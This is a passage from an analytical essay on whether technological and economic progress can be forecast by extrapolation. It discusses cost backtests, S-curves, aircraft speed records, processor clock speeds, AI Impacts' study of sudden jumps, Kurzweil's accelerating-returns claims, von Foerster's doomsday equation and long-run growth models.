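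Farmer and Lafond classed 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, including metals such as aluminium. Many of those records come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end just before the oil price roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Because many of the chemicals are made from oil or natural gas, a few more years of data would have provided a much harder test.

Many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years. Testing a twenty-year forecast requires at least 26 years of data, and only nine of the 53 records are that long. The evidence for forecasts of five or ten years is therefore much better than the evidence for forecasts of twenty.

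Changes in quality make costs hard to interpret. Televisions have improved enormously, so the cost of a set understates progress. Cleaner and safer power stations cost more to build, which looks like a lack of progress in the data. Farmer and Lafond argue that better measurements would probably make the forecasts more accurate. This is plausible for random errors in the data, but not for the selection of technologies, because correcting that could make the method look worse.

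The formulas may also work less well for broader measures of progress. *Technological knowledge progress* applies them to technological knowledge in 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017. Moore's law fits the expected pattern, but the formulas give widely different doubling times.

Cost records also can't be used to predict when a product will be invented, because each record begins after someone has invented the product and started to make it. Later inventions affect the record only as shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of 57% a year, with yearly shocks almost as large as the trend. A forecaster could have extrapolated this fall without knowing which new sequencing machines would cause it, but could not have used it to predict when the first machine of a new kind would appear.

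### Steady rates and rising rates

Of the four claims people make when they call progress predictable, the backtests give the most support to the second, that technology will improve at its past rate. For technologies with a clear record of improvement, the past rate is a useful guide for about ten years, with errors that often reach a factor of two or more. The backtests support the first claim, that technology will go on improving, less than they seem to, because the researchers selected technologies that were improving. They provide no support for the fourth claim, that a particular invention will arrive by a given date.

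The third claim is that the rate of progress will keep rising. The tests were not designed to detect this, since both Moore's law and the random walk have a constant average rate. The test results are mild evidence against acceleration in individual technologies over a decade or two. Older data improved the forecasts, and progress at long horizons was slightly slower than expected, whereas a rising rate would have made it faster. The recent fall in solar prices is a doubtful exception because of below-cost selling.

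A slow acceleration could easily have escaped notice. Suppose a technology's rate of improvement rises from 5% a year to 10% over a century. In twenty years it rises by only one percentage point. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 8%, an estimate of the rate from sixteen yearly changes is typically wrong by two points, so the increase would be too small to detect. Nagy and colleagues themselves cite evidence that progress in information technology has sped up over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over short ones.

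## Trends that broke, levelled off or jumped

Backtests measure the average error of extrapolation, but they don't show why a trend breaks or whether anyone could have predicted it. Histories of particular trends are more useful for that, although a slowdown is hard to recognise while growth is still fast.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see from below

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write as

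$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right)y$$

where $y$ is the technology's level, $L$ its ceiling and $k$ its initial growth rate. Dividing by $y$ gives the percentage growth rate, $k(1-y/L)$. The last column of the table assumes that the technology initially doubles every two years.

| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate, as a share of the initial rate | Years since the level was 1% of the ceiling |
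|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 7 |
| 25% | 75% | 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 13 |
| 90% | 10% | 20 |

Over the first seven years, growth averages 33.3% a year, compared with 34.7% for a pure exponential (both with continuous compounding). If yearly shocks were as large as those in solar prices, about 15%, an estimate of that average would typically be off by nearly six percentage points, so a slowdown of 1.4 points would be too small to detect. Six years after that, the growth rate is half what it was at the start.

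Three perfect measurements of a logistic process are enough to calculate its ceiling. But technologies may not slow down the way a logistic curve does. Sandberg and colleagues describe S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until half their ceiling and then slow. Even perfect data from before that point contain no information about the ceiling. Similarly, when a product's first buyers differ from everyone else, early sales may not show how many other people will want it.

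Sandberg and colleagues find that when forecasters fit a logistic curve to early data, the estimated ceiling tends to be about twice the current level, which puts the curve's midpoint near the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that fitted ceilings are often too low, especially when the data are noisy, and recommends favouring the fit with the highest ceiling. In July 2020, for example, researchers used a logistic model to forecast a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production was still growing well after 2000.

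Sandberg and colleagues recommend learning as much as possible about the process behind the curve. In a simulation, they took five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they treated it as known. This supports their advice less than it seems to, because the estimates varied more when the growth rate was known, so the typical error was about the same. They also started by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Their advice is sensible, but forecasters need to know not only the growth rate but also what will eventually stop the growth.

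### Aircraft speed

From 1903 until the mid-1950s, the speed record for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power rose by an average of 16 mph a year, first with propellers and then with jets. In March 1956 Peter Twiss flew a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, at 1,132 mph. He beat the previous record by 310 mph, or 37%, according to Flight's *Speed Record* (1956). At the old rate, a gain that large would have taken 19 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that the record then rose by an average of 129 mph a year until 1965.

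The airspeed record has stood since 1976, when an American spy plane, the SR-71, reached 2,193 mph, only 6% faster than the 1965 record. Someone who extended the 1956–65 trend would have expected almost 10,000 mph by now.

In 1961, the science writer G. Harry Stine extrapolated the speed trend along a hyperbolic curve. He wrote that it predicted crewed vehicles with "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and that they might arrive sooner. *STINE*, an online post, quotes the passage.

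Air resistance and heat made each further gain in speed harder. Air resistance rises roughly with the square of speed, so the power needed rises with its cube, and flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. At three times the speed of sound, the air also heats an aircraft's skin enough to weaken aluminium, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium. Faster flight was still possible, and in 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 4,520 mph.

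Demand for speed also fell. Once missiles could cross an ocean in under half an hour, armed forces had less use for faster bombers. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used a lot of fuel per passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying that fast over most land. Most airlines wanted cheaper flights. *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, a study for NASA by Rosenberg and Thompson, found that each new airliner had increased speed multiplied by passenger capacity enough to keep lowering the operating cost per passenger mile. *Stalling Progress in Aviation*, a post on the blog Chicago Boyz, argues that the basic science for another breakthrough in aircraft performance already exists.

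Airliners seem to have stopped getting faster because of a lack of demand, since manufacturers had already built one that flew twice as fast as today's. It is hard to tell whether cost or lack of demand stopped the outright speed record from rising, because flying faster became more expensive just as another few hundred miles an hour became less valuable to the military.

### Clock speeds

*The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) quotes the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who observes that people around 1950 imagined a future of faster transport, while the big improvements came in computing. But one of the best-known trends in computing also stopped.

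A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps its circuits take each second. Intel's fastest chips went from 66 million steps a second (66 MHz) in 1993 to 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in late 2004, doubling about every two years. At that rate they would have reached nearly 3,900 GHz by late 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop chip that year reached 6.2 GHz.

The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

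$$P = C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch it, $V$ is the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why smaller transistors could run faster without overheating. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by 30%, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The capacitance and voltage also fall by 30%, and the clock can run about 43% faster. The power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about half of what it was, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

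Engineers can shrink transistors and raise clock speeds without increasing the heat from each square millimetre only if they lower the voltage each time. At low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off, and by the mid-2000s the leakage had become too large for engineers to keep lowering the voltage at the old pace. If the voltage stays the same, a shrink that multiplies capacitance by 0.7 and clock speed by 1.43 leaves the power per transistor unchanged, so twice as many transistors in the same area give off twice the heat. Even at an unchanged clock speed, the heat from each square millimetre would rise by about 40%. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz chip, and the next year it began selling chips with two processors.

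In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil wrote that every two years chips held twice as many transistors and ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled. He assumed that both trends would continue together, but by 2005 chip speeds had stopped doubling every two years. Transistor counts roughly kept to that pace until at least 2014, though only because research effort kept rising.

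Whether the trend in computing ended in 2004 depends on the measure. Clock speed had nearly stopped growing, but the number of transistors on a chip was still rising. Calculations per second per dollar, the measure Kurzweil preferred, also kept improving, because engineers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at the same time. This measure works well for tasks that a program can split into many parts, such as drawing an image, but overstates the gain for tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before.

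### Do new technologies take over in time?

Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve, but claims that when one "paradigm", or basic approach, nears its limit, another takes over, so the broader trend remains exponential. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that at least twenty more were candidates to replace Moore's law. He admitted that people can't always predict which will succeed, but said that one invariably does.

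Engineers often measure a telecommunications link by its bandwidth-distance product, the amount of information it carries each second multiplied by how far the signal travels before equipment must renew it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that this measure grew from 1840 to 2015, through a series of very different technologies, without ever getting ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

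Transatlantic cables went through one such change. The first transatlantic telephone cable, opened in 1956, could initially carry 36 calls at once. A copper cable laid in 1976 could carry about 4,000, so capacity had doubled about every three years. At that rate, a cable laid in 1988 should have carried about 68,000 calls, but the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which opened that year, could carry about 40,000. Fibre had kept capacity growing, though somewhat behind the old trend. It then improved much faster than copper had, and by 2018 the best cable could carry hundreds of thousands of times as much as the first fibre one.

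A forecaster in 1976 who assumed that something would replace copper would have done well, even without knowing what. This supports the argument that people can sometimes predict a rate of progress without predicting the discoveries behind it.

Kurzweil wrote that his law applies to all of technology, and aircraft speed is a counterexample. Jets replaced propellers, but rockets did not replace jets, except in missiles and spaceflight. He suggested in his talk that a new paradigm appears only where people still need one. That could explain aircraft speed, but it doesn't explain clock speeds. No new technology took over there, although programmers would gladly have paid for a 100 GHz processor because many programs are hard to split across several processors. Laboratories were already testing transistors made from faster materials than silicon.

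Choosing the measure afterwards makes the claim almost impossible to refute. If clock speed stalls, a defender can switch to calculations per dollar, and if aircraft stop getting faster, they can switch to cost per passenger mile. A fair test requires choosing the measure in advance. Kurzweil did this for computing in 2001, and calculations per dollar kept rising, though they did not keep doubling every year. He was less accurate about what would replace Moore's law, which he expected to end by 2019. He predicted three-dimensional circuits and favoured carbon nanotubes for building them. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, but most processors still use a single layer of silicon transistors.

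Stross, like Kurzweil, thinks overlapping S-curves can look like one continuous curve. The overall trend can therefore continue, but there is no guarantee that the next S-curve will start in time.

### AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps

A trend can also break when progress suddenly jumps far ahead of it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for such jumps to judge whether AI might improve abruptly. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching the internet for graphs with abrupt changes. The group then looked for cases with usable data and ended up with 38 trends.

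The researchers measured jumps in years of progress at the past rate. Suppose a machine produced 600 units five years ago, and output had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new model produces 800, it has made 100 years of progress at that rate in five years, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. The group called jumps of at least ten years "substantial" and those of at least a hundred "large". A researcher then called a jump "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, since a point far off a sparse or erratic record is less surprising.

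AI Impacts found 88 substantial jumps. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. These 14 came from ten events, some of which affected more than one trend.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
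| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
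| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Large, robust jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends (32%) and accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's progress. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a rough upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, estimates that about 4 in 50 technologies would have a large, robust jump, and suggests that this may be too high.

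Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes large ones much easier to find in slow trends. Explosives had become only about four times as powerful for their weight in a thousand years, so any big improvement equalled centuries of progress at the earlier rate. If a technology's cost falls by 10% a year, a hundred-year jump requires it to fall almost 38,000-fold at once. The largest jumps therefore have little bearing on fields that improve quickly, such as computing. Neither of the AI trends in the study, in chess and image recognition, contained a jump of even ten years.

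The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The researchers normally assumed linear or exponential growth, but British warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

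Many famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin, for example, did not produce one in American deaths from syphilis. After printing arrived in Europe, book production began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, but the group could not identify a clear jump. Changes in growth rate like this one may matter more to forecasters than jumps. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, when jet-propelled cars replaced wheel-driven ones in the early 1960s, the land speed record began rising by 164 mph a year instead of 1.8. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters who assume that the old rate will resume after a jump will often underestimate later progress.

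### Description and prediction

In *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020), Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, distinguishes describing how a trend developed from working out what a forecaster would have predicted at the time. Because of this difference, these figures don't measure how often extrapolation fails.

Records from after the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919 show that steamships had been getting faster at a linear rate. At that rate, they would have needed about 500 years to match the flight's speed. But before the flight, their progress could have looked exponential. A forecaster who extended an exponential trend would have expected ships to reach that speed much sooner, and so would have been wrong by fewer years.

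Transatlantic telegraphy improved abruptly with the second cable. The first took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month, while the second worked about as well as other good cables of its day. In 1865, a sensible forecaster would have asked when someone would pay for another attempt, rather than extrapolating from the history of transatlantic messages.

AI Impacts mostly described past trends rather than reconstructing forecasts, partly because it is hard to know what a forecaster at the time would have known or predicted. Backtests are better for measuring how often extrapolation fails.

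### Which breaks could people have foreseen?

People could have foreseen some of these jumps by looking at a second trend. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 mph, roughly the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft then gained speed faster than ships. By the time an aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic nonstop, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace makes a similar argument about missiles. An unpowered missile needs a starting speed of roughly 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have predicted that the first rocket with enough range would break the speed record by a huge margin.

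Engineers often know about physical limits in advance too, but not when they will take effect. In 1974, Dennard and his colleagues noted that leakage would not shrink along with everything else in a transistor. Thirty years later, Intel was still planning a 4 GHz chip, which it cancelled only a few months before it was due to go on sale. Engineers had found ways around so many earlier obstacles that it was hard to know how seriously to take a warning about the next one.

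New science is much harder to foresee. In 1957 physicists developed a theory that explained superconductivity and seemed to rule it out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a related one reached over 90 kelvin the next year. A forecaster who relied on the best available theory would have been more confident in the wrong answer than one who extended the trend. Nuclear weapons were partly foreseeable. Before 1938, physicists could estimate the energy in a uranium nucleus, but they had not yet discovered fission, which could release it. By 1945 some of them knew the weapons were coming, but the project was secret.

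Other breaks depended on what a few people wanted. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, though its intended route never had enough passengers. The German army built the Paris Gun largely to frighten Parisians, and its shells rose 25 miles because they had to reach a target 75 miles away. People who knew about the plans could have predicted both jumps a few years ahead, but nobody could have predicted them from a graph of the earlier trend.

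Even manufacturers can misjudge demand. In the 1960s Boeing expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance passenger travel. It therefore put the 747's cockpit above the main deck, leaving room for a cargo door in the nose when airlines no longer needed the plane for passengers.

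## Very long growth series and the claim of acceleration

Records of a few decades are too short to show a slow acceleration. People who believe that progress keeps speeding up therefore rely on much longer ones, such as lists of turning points since the first stone tools, a century of data on calculating machines, or estimates of world population and output over ten thousand years. They argue that if the rate of progress has risen throughout, the rise is a trend that forecasters can extend.

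### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known version of this argument is Kurzweil's 2001 "law of accelerating returns". It rests on two feedbacks. People use each generation of tools to build the next, which makes progress exponential. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which raises the percentage growth rate. Kurzweil calls the result "double" exponential growth. This is acceleration in the strict sense, but the curve does not reach infinity at any finite date.

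Ray Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, so that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years, which is nearly as bold a claim.

Kurzweil also expected the first 25 years of the century to bring a hundred years of progress. Those years are over, but nobody can say whether he was right, because a "year of progress" has no agreed measure. Testing the law requires something measurable.

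### Who chose the milestones?

One of Kurzweil's charts shows major events in biological and technological evolution, from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades.

A list of events can produce this line even if nothing has accelerated. Suppose a historian picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the line is perfectly straight. A historian in 1500 using the same method would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500. People know more about recent events and divide them more finely, so the events on any list they make are likely to be closer together toward the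 present.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re* (2000), published on the website Edge, whether Kurzweil was playing "connect-the-dots" with arbitrary milestones. Lanier saw bursts of progress in particular sciences, such as physics around 1900 and biology a century later, rather than a general acceleration.

The journalist Kevin Drum also objected to the chart, in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), and extended its line beyond the present. Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid", arguing that forecasters can extend a straight line only on a linear time axis. He said the chart was meant to show only that acceleration had happened. That is a fair point about the graph, but it means the chart can't be used as a forecast, and the choice of events still affects what it shows about the past.

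The physicist Theodore Modis had collected the data, and his *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) used thirteen lists of milestones running from the big bang to the present. When Kurzweil presented fifteen lists as independent evidence, Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that they were not independent. One list had come without dates, so Modis had added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, which the other lists had influenced. A third came from a biology professor's class assignment. The fifteenth, which Kurzweil had added, was an average of thirteen of the others.

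Modis accepts that change has accelerated, but thinks it follows an S-curve and is now near its fastest. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* compares two forecasts. An exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis saw none. The S-curve implied one in about 2033. The first trend is only loosely exponential, because the gaps between milestones shrink by a constant percentage per milestone, not per year. Gaps that roughly halve each time add up to a finite total, so the curve is hyperbolic in calendar time and reaches infinity around 2021, a forecast that has clearly failed.

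The S-curve has not predicted very well either. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his S-curve predicted and fifteen years later than the exponential predicted. He now expects the next cluster around 2050, with less effect than AI. His new curve peaks between the last two of his fourteen milestones. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted S-curves tend to put their midpoint near the present, so the position of this peak is weak evidence that change is about to slow.

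The milestones fit more than one kind of curve. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev fitted them with a hyperbola that reaches infinity near 2029. The same list has supported forecasts of a slowdown and of a singularity within a few years of each other. Modis also decides for himself what counts as a milestone, and someone who counted the smartphone could say the exponential forecast for 2008 came true.

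### A century of computing

Machines are easier to compare than milestones. Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed an inflation-adjusted $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his estimate, that speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that people had applied Moore's law far beyond the chips it described, often without checking the data. The economist Arnold Kling notes that Tuomi found slower doubling under every common version of the law, perhaps closer to once every three years. He adds that the difference matters a great deal for long-range predictions like Kurzweil's.

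Tuomi later criticised Kurzweil's own figures, and Kurzweil replied in 2003 that many separate measures of computing showed exponential growth. This is good evidence that computers improved exponentially, but a much weaker defence of the law of accelerating returns, which requires the doubling time to keep falling. A few wrong figures for early machines could make the doubling time appear to fall, or hide a real fall.

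A longer record suggests a break instead of a gradual acceleration. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), William Nordhaus compared machines with people calculating by hand and found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, after which improvement was much faster.

The strongest statistical evidence for acceleration comes from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They examined six records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject growth at a constant percentage rate but not growth with shrinking doubling times. They left open whether the pattern would last.

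These results are compatible with the backtests, since a rate that rises over a century can look constant over twenty years. But rejecting a constant rate does not show that the rate rose smoothly. A single jump, like the one Nordhaus found, would also make a constant rate fit badly, and it would be no reason to expect another jump.

More recent data count against continued acceleration. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI programs. They found that calculations per second per dollar still grew exponentially between 2006 and 2021, doubling about every two and a half years. The measures are not identical, but if Kurzweil's estimates for the twentieth century are right, the doubling time fell from three years to one and then rose again.

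Nordmann doubts that technology in general has accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and he thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have mattered less. These are also chosen milestones, and readers replied with long lists of inventions he had missed. His stronger evidence is child mortality, which fell by 80% in industrialised countries during her lifetime.

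Even if technology had accelerated, Nordmann adds, the singularity would be a "simple-minded" extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts predicted that these interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they had ignored how hard users must concentrate to send each bit. In 2023 two American teams reported that brain implants had let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation. The enthusiasts were wrong about the date, but they were closer than anyone who expected the technology to stay at a few letters a minute.

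### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

World population is a better test than either milestones or computing, because people can count it and the data cover a much longer period. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published *Doomsday* in the journal *Science*. They fitted population estimates for the previous two thousand years with

$$N = \frac{179 \text{ billion}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

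where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The curve is hyperbolic. It reaches infinity when $t$ is 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says that it matched past data "with startling accuracy".

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
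| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

By early October 2026, the equation gave well over a trillion people, while the real number was about 8.3 billion.

Actual population stayed above the forecast curve for decades, until about 1995, even though population growth had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fallen. By 1995 it was about 1.5%, half the 3% the equation required. Someone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was on course for some thirty years after the growth rate began to fall. To test a claim of acceleration, a forecaster has to watch the growth rate, because the total takes much longer to fall below the curve.

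### Kremer's mechanism

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained why population might have followed such a curve by combining two old ideas. The first is Malthus's argument that whenever people can grow more food, they have more surviving children, until income per person is back at subsistence. Technology then limits population. The second is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it.

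In the simplest version, $A$ is technology, $N$ is population, and $b$ and $c$ are constants:

$$N = bA, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = cNA$$

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = b\frac{dA}{dt} = cN^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{1}{c\,(t^* - t)}$$

The second equation on the first line is the idea production function with everybody counted as a researcher. The percentage growth rate of population is $cN$, so the growth rate doubles whenever population doubles, and population becomes infinite at date $t^*$. This is almost exactly von Foerster's curve, which has an exponent of 0.99, while the mechanism implies 1.

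Kremer tested whether more people produce more ideas, using population estimates going back to one million BC. He found that for most of history, population grew faster when it was larger. He also used a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island, near Tasmania, from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have advanced furthest by 1500, and the regions did rank in that order. Tasmanians had some of the simplest tools known, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

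The experiment is more persuasive than the fitted curve because it compares separate societies over the same period. But it includes only five societies, and they differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

The feedback can still accelerate growth as ideas get harder to find, provided they don't get harder to find too quickly. If land accounts for a third of farm output, a technology that is 1% better can support about 3% more people at the same income. If everyone also looks for ideas and nobody duplicates anyone else's work, growth accelerates as long as the exponent $p$ is above −2. Measurements by Bloom and colleagues imply a $p$ of roughly −2 for the modern US economy, but nobody has measured it for ancient farming.

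The mechanism stops when higher income no longer leads to more births. In the nineteenth century, technology in the industrialising countries began to improve faster than population could grow, and income rose well above subsistence. Richer families then started having fewer children. Population no longer followed technology, so the first equation, $N = bA$, and the hyperbola that depended on it no longer held. Kremer included this change in his model. People still found ideas, but these raised incomes instead of population.

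### Growth modes or a single curve

Researchers have applied similar methods to world output, the total value of everything people produce. The two best-known studies both project that growth will accelerate dramatically this century, but they differ on the shape of past growth.

| | Hanson (2000) | Roodman (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | World output over about two million years | World output since 10,000 BC |
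| Past growth | A series of exponential modes, each far faster than the last | One process whose growth rate tends to rise with output, with random shocks |
| Projection | A new mode within about a century, with output doubling every two weeks or less | Infinite output, with a median date of 2047 |

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes three modes of growth, in which world output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. In each earlier mode, output grew by a factor of a few hundred before the next mode began. That is about eight doublings, which industry completes in little more than a century, so Hanson thought another mode could begin soon.

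Growth sped up about 280-fold in the first transition and 60-fold in the second. Another speedup in that range would cut today's doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson's fits gave the even shorter time in the table. He also considered a much slower new mode in which output doubles every two years. Even if that mode lasted twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, it would end after forty years.

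All of this depends on two transitions. Armstrong objects that either could easily have happened thousands of years earlier or later, which particularly weakens the case for the predicted timing of a third. Two cases are also very little evidence of how large a third would be, or whether there will be one.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman instead fitted a single equation to the historical data, with a growth rate that depends on the size of the economy. Von Foerster's curve had no random element, so it gave one date. Roodman added random shocks at every moment of growth. A plague or an invention changes output, which changes later growth, so the effect of early luck can build up over centuries. He then used the equation to calculate a range of possible futures.

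Roodman took the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast. He showed that output can also collapse in a model of this kind when natural resources are added. He also found that growth during the Industrial Revolution was surprisingly fast by his model's standards, and that recent growth has been surprisingly slow. Random shocks can account for a few surprises, but many years of growth on the same side of the forecast suggest that something is missing from the model.

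### How good are the ancient data?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, challenged the evidence for a smooth acceleration in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that ancient population estimates are mostly rough guesses, and that output estimates also require guessing income. He also thought that the hyperbolic fit depended too heavily on the contrast between the industrial era and everything before it. A single large change around the Industrial Revolution would explain that contrast equally well.

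The early acceleration in population growth depends on which estimates are used. A widely used atlas of population history, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, average growth rises from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. The United Nations has published estimates of 300 million for AD 1 and 500 million for 1500. With those figures and the same starting point, growth slows from 0.043% to 0.034%.

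In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that growth accelerated gradually. He lists the doubling times of world output, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

By these figures, output was already doubling much faster before 1765, when industry was still a tiny part of the world economy. If that is right, one jump around 1800 is not enough to explain the record. But the argument depends on the first two or three rows, which Garfinkel has most reason to distrust. This version of DeLong's figures also leaves out the extra value of new kinds of goods, an omission that matters more for the later rows.

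Christiano accepts that growth has slowed since about 1975, but still thinks "the smart money" is on it eventually accelerating again. He has little idea whether this will begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. He argues that expecting forty years of slowing growth to continue is also extrapolation, and feels safer only because people have lived through the slowdown. A commenter replied that the slowdown is itself unusual. Earlier in history, three doublings of world output had normally brought faster growth, but over the three doublings since 1965 the growth rate fell from around 6% a year to 3.5%.

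Holden Karnofsky replied to Garfinkel in *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published Roodman's study. He considers the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth, and says he is far from confident. His main reply is that even if history consists of separate growth modes, a still faster one could follow, as Hanson suggested. He grants that there are no very strong reasons to expect the modes to follow a pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker without a smooth acceleration.

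Karnofsky is right that the past doesn't rule out a large change in the growth rate. The claim that growth has always been about 2% or 3% a year relies on only a small part of the record. But this only supports keeping the possibility open, and doesn't help predict when the change would happen. Garfinkel's criticism matters most for forecasts like 2047, which require one curve to hold through the whole series.

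### The slowdown in rich countries

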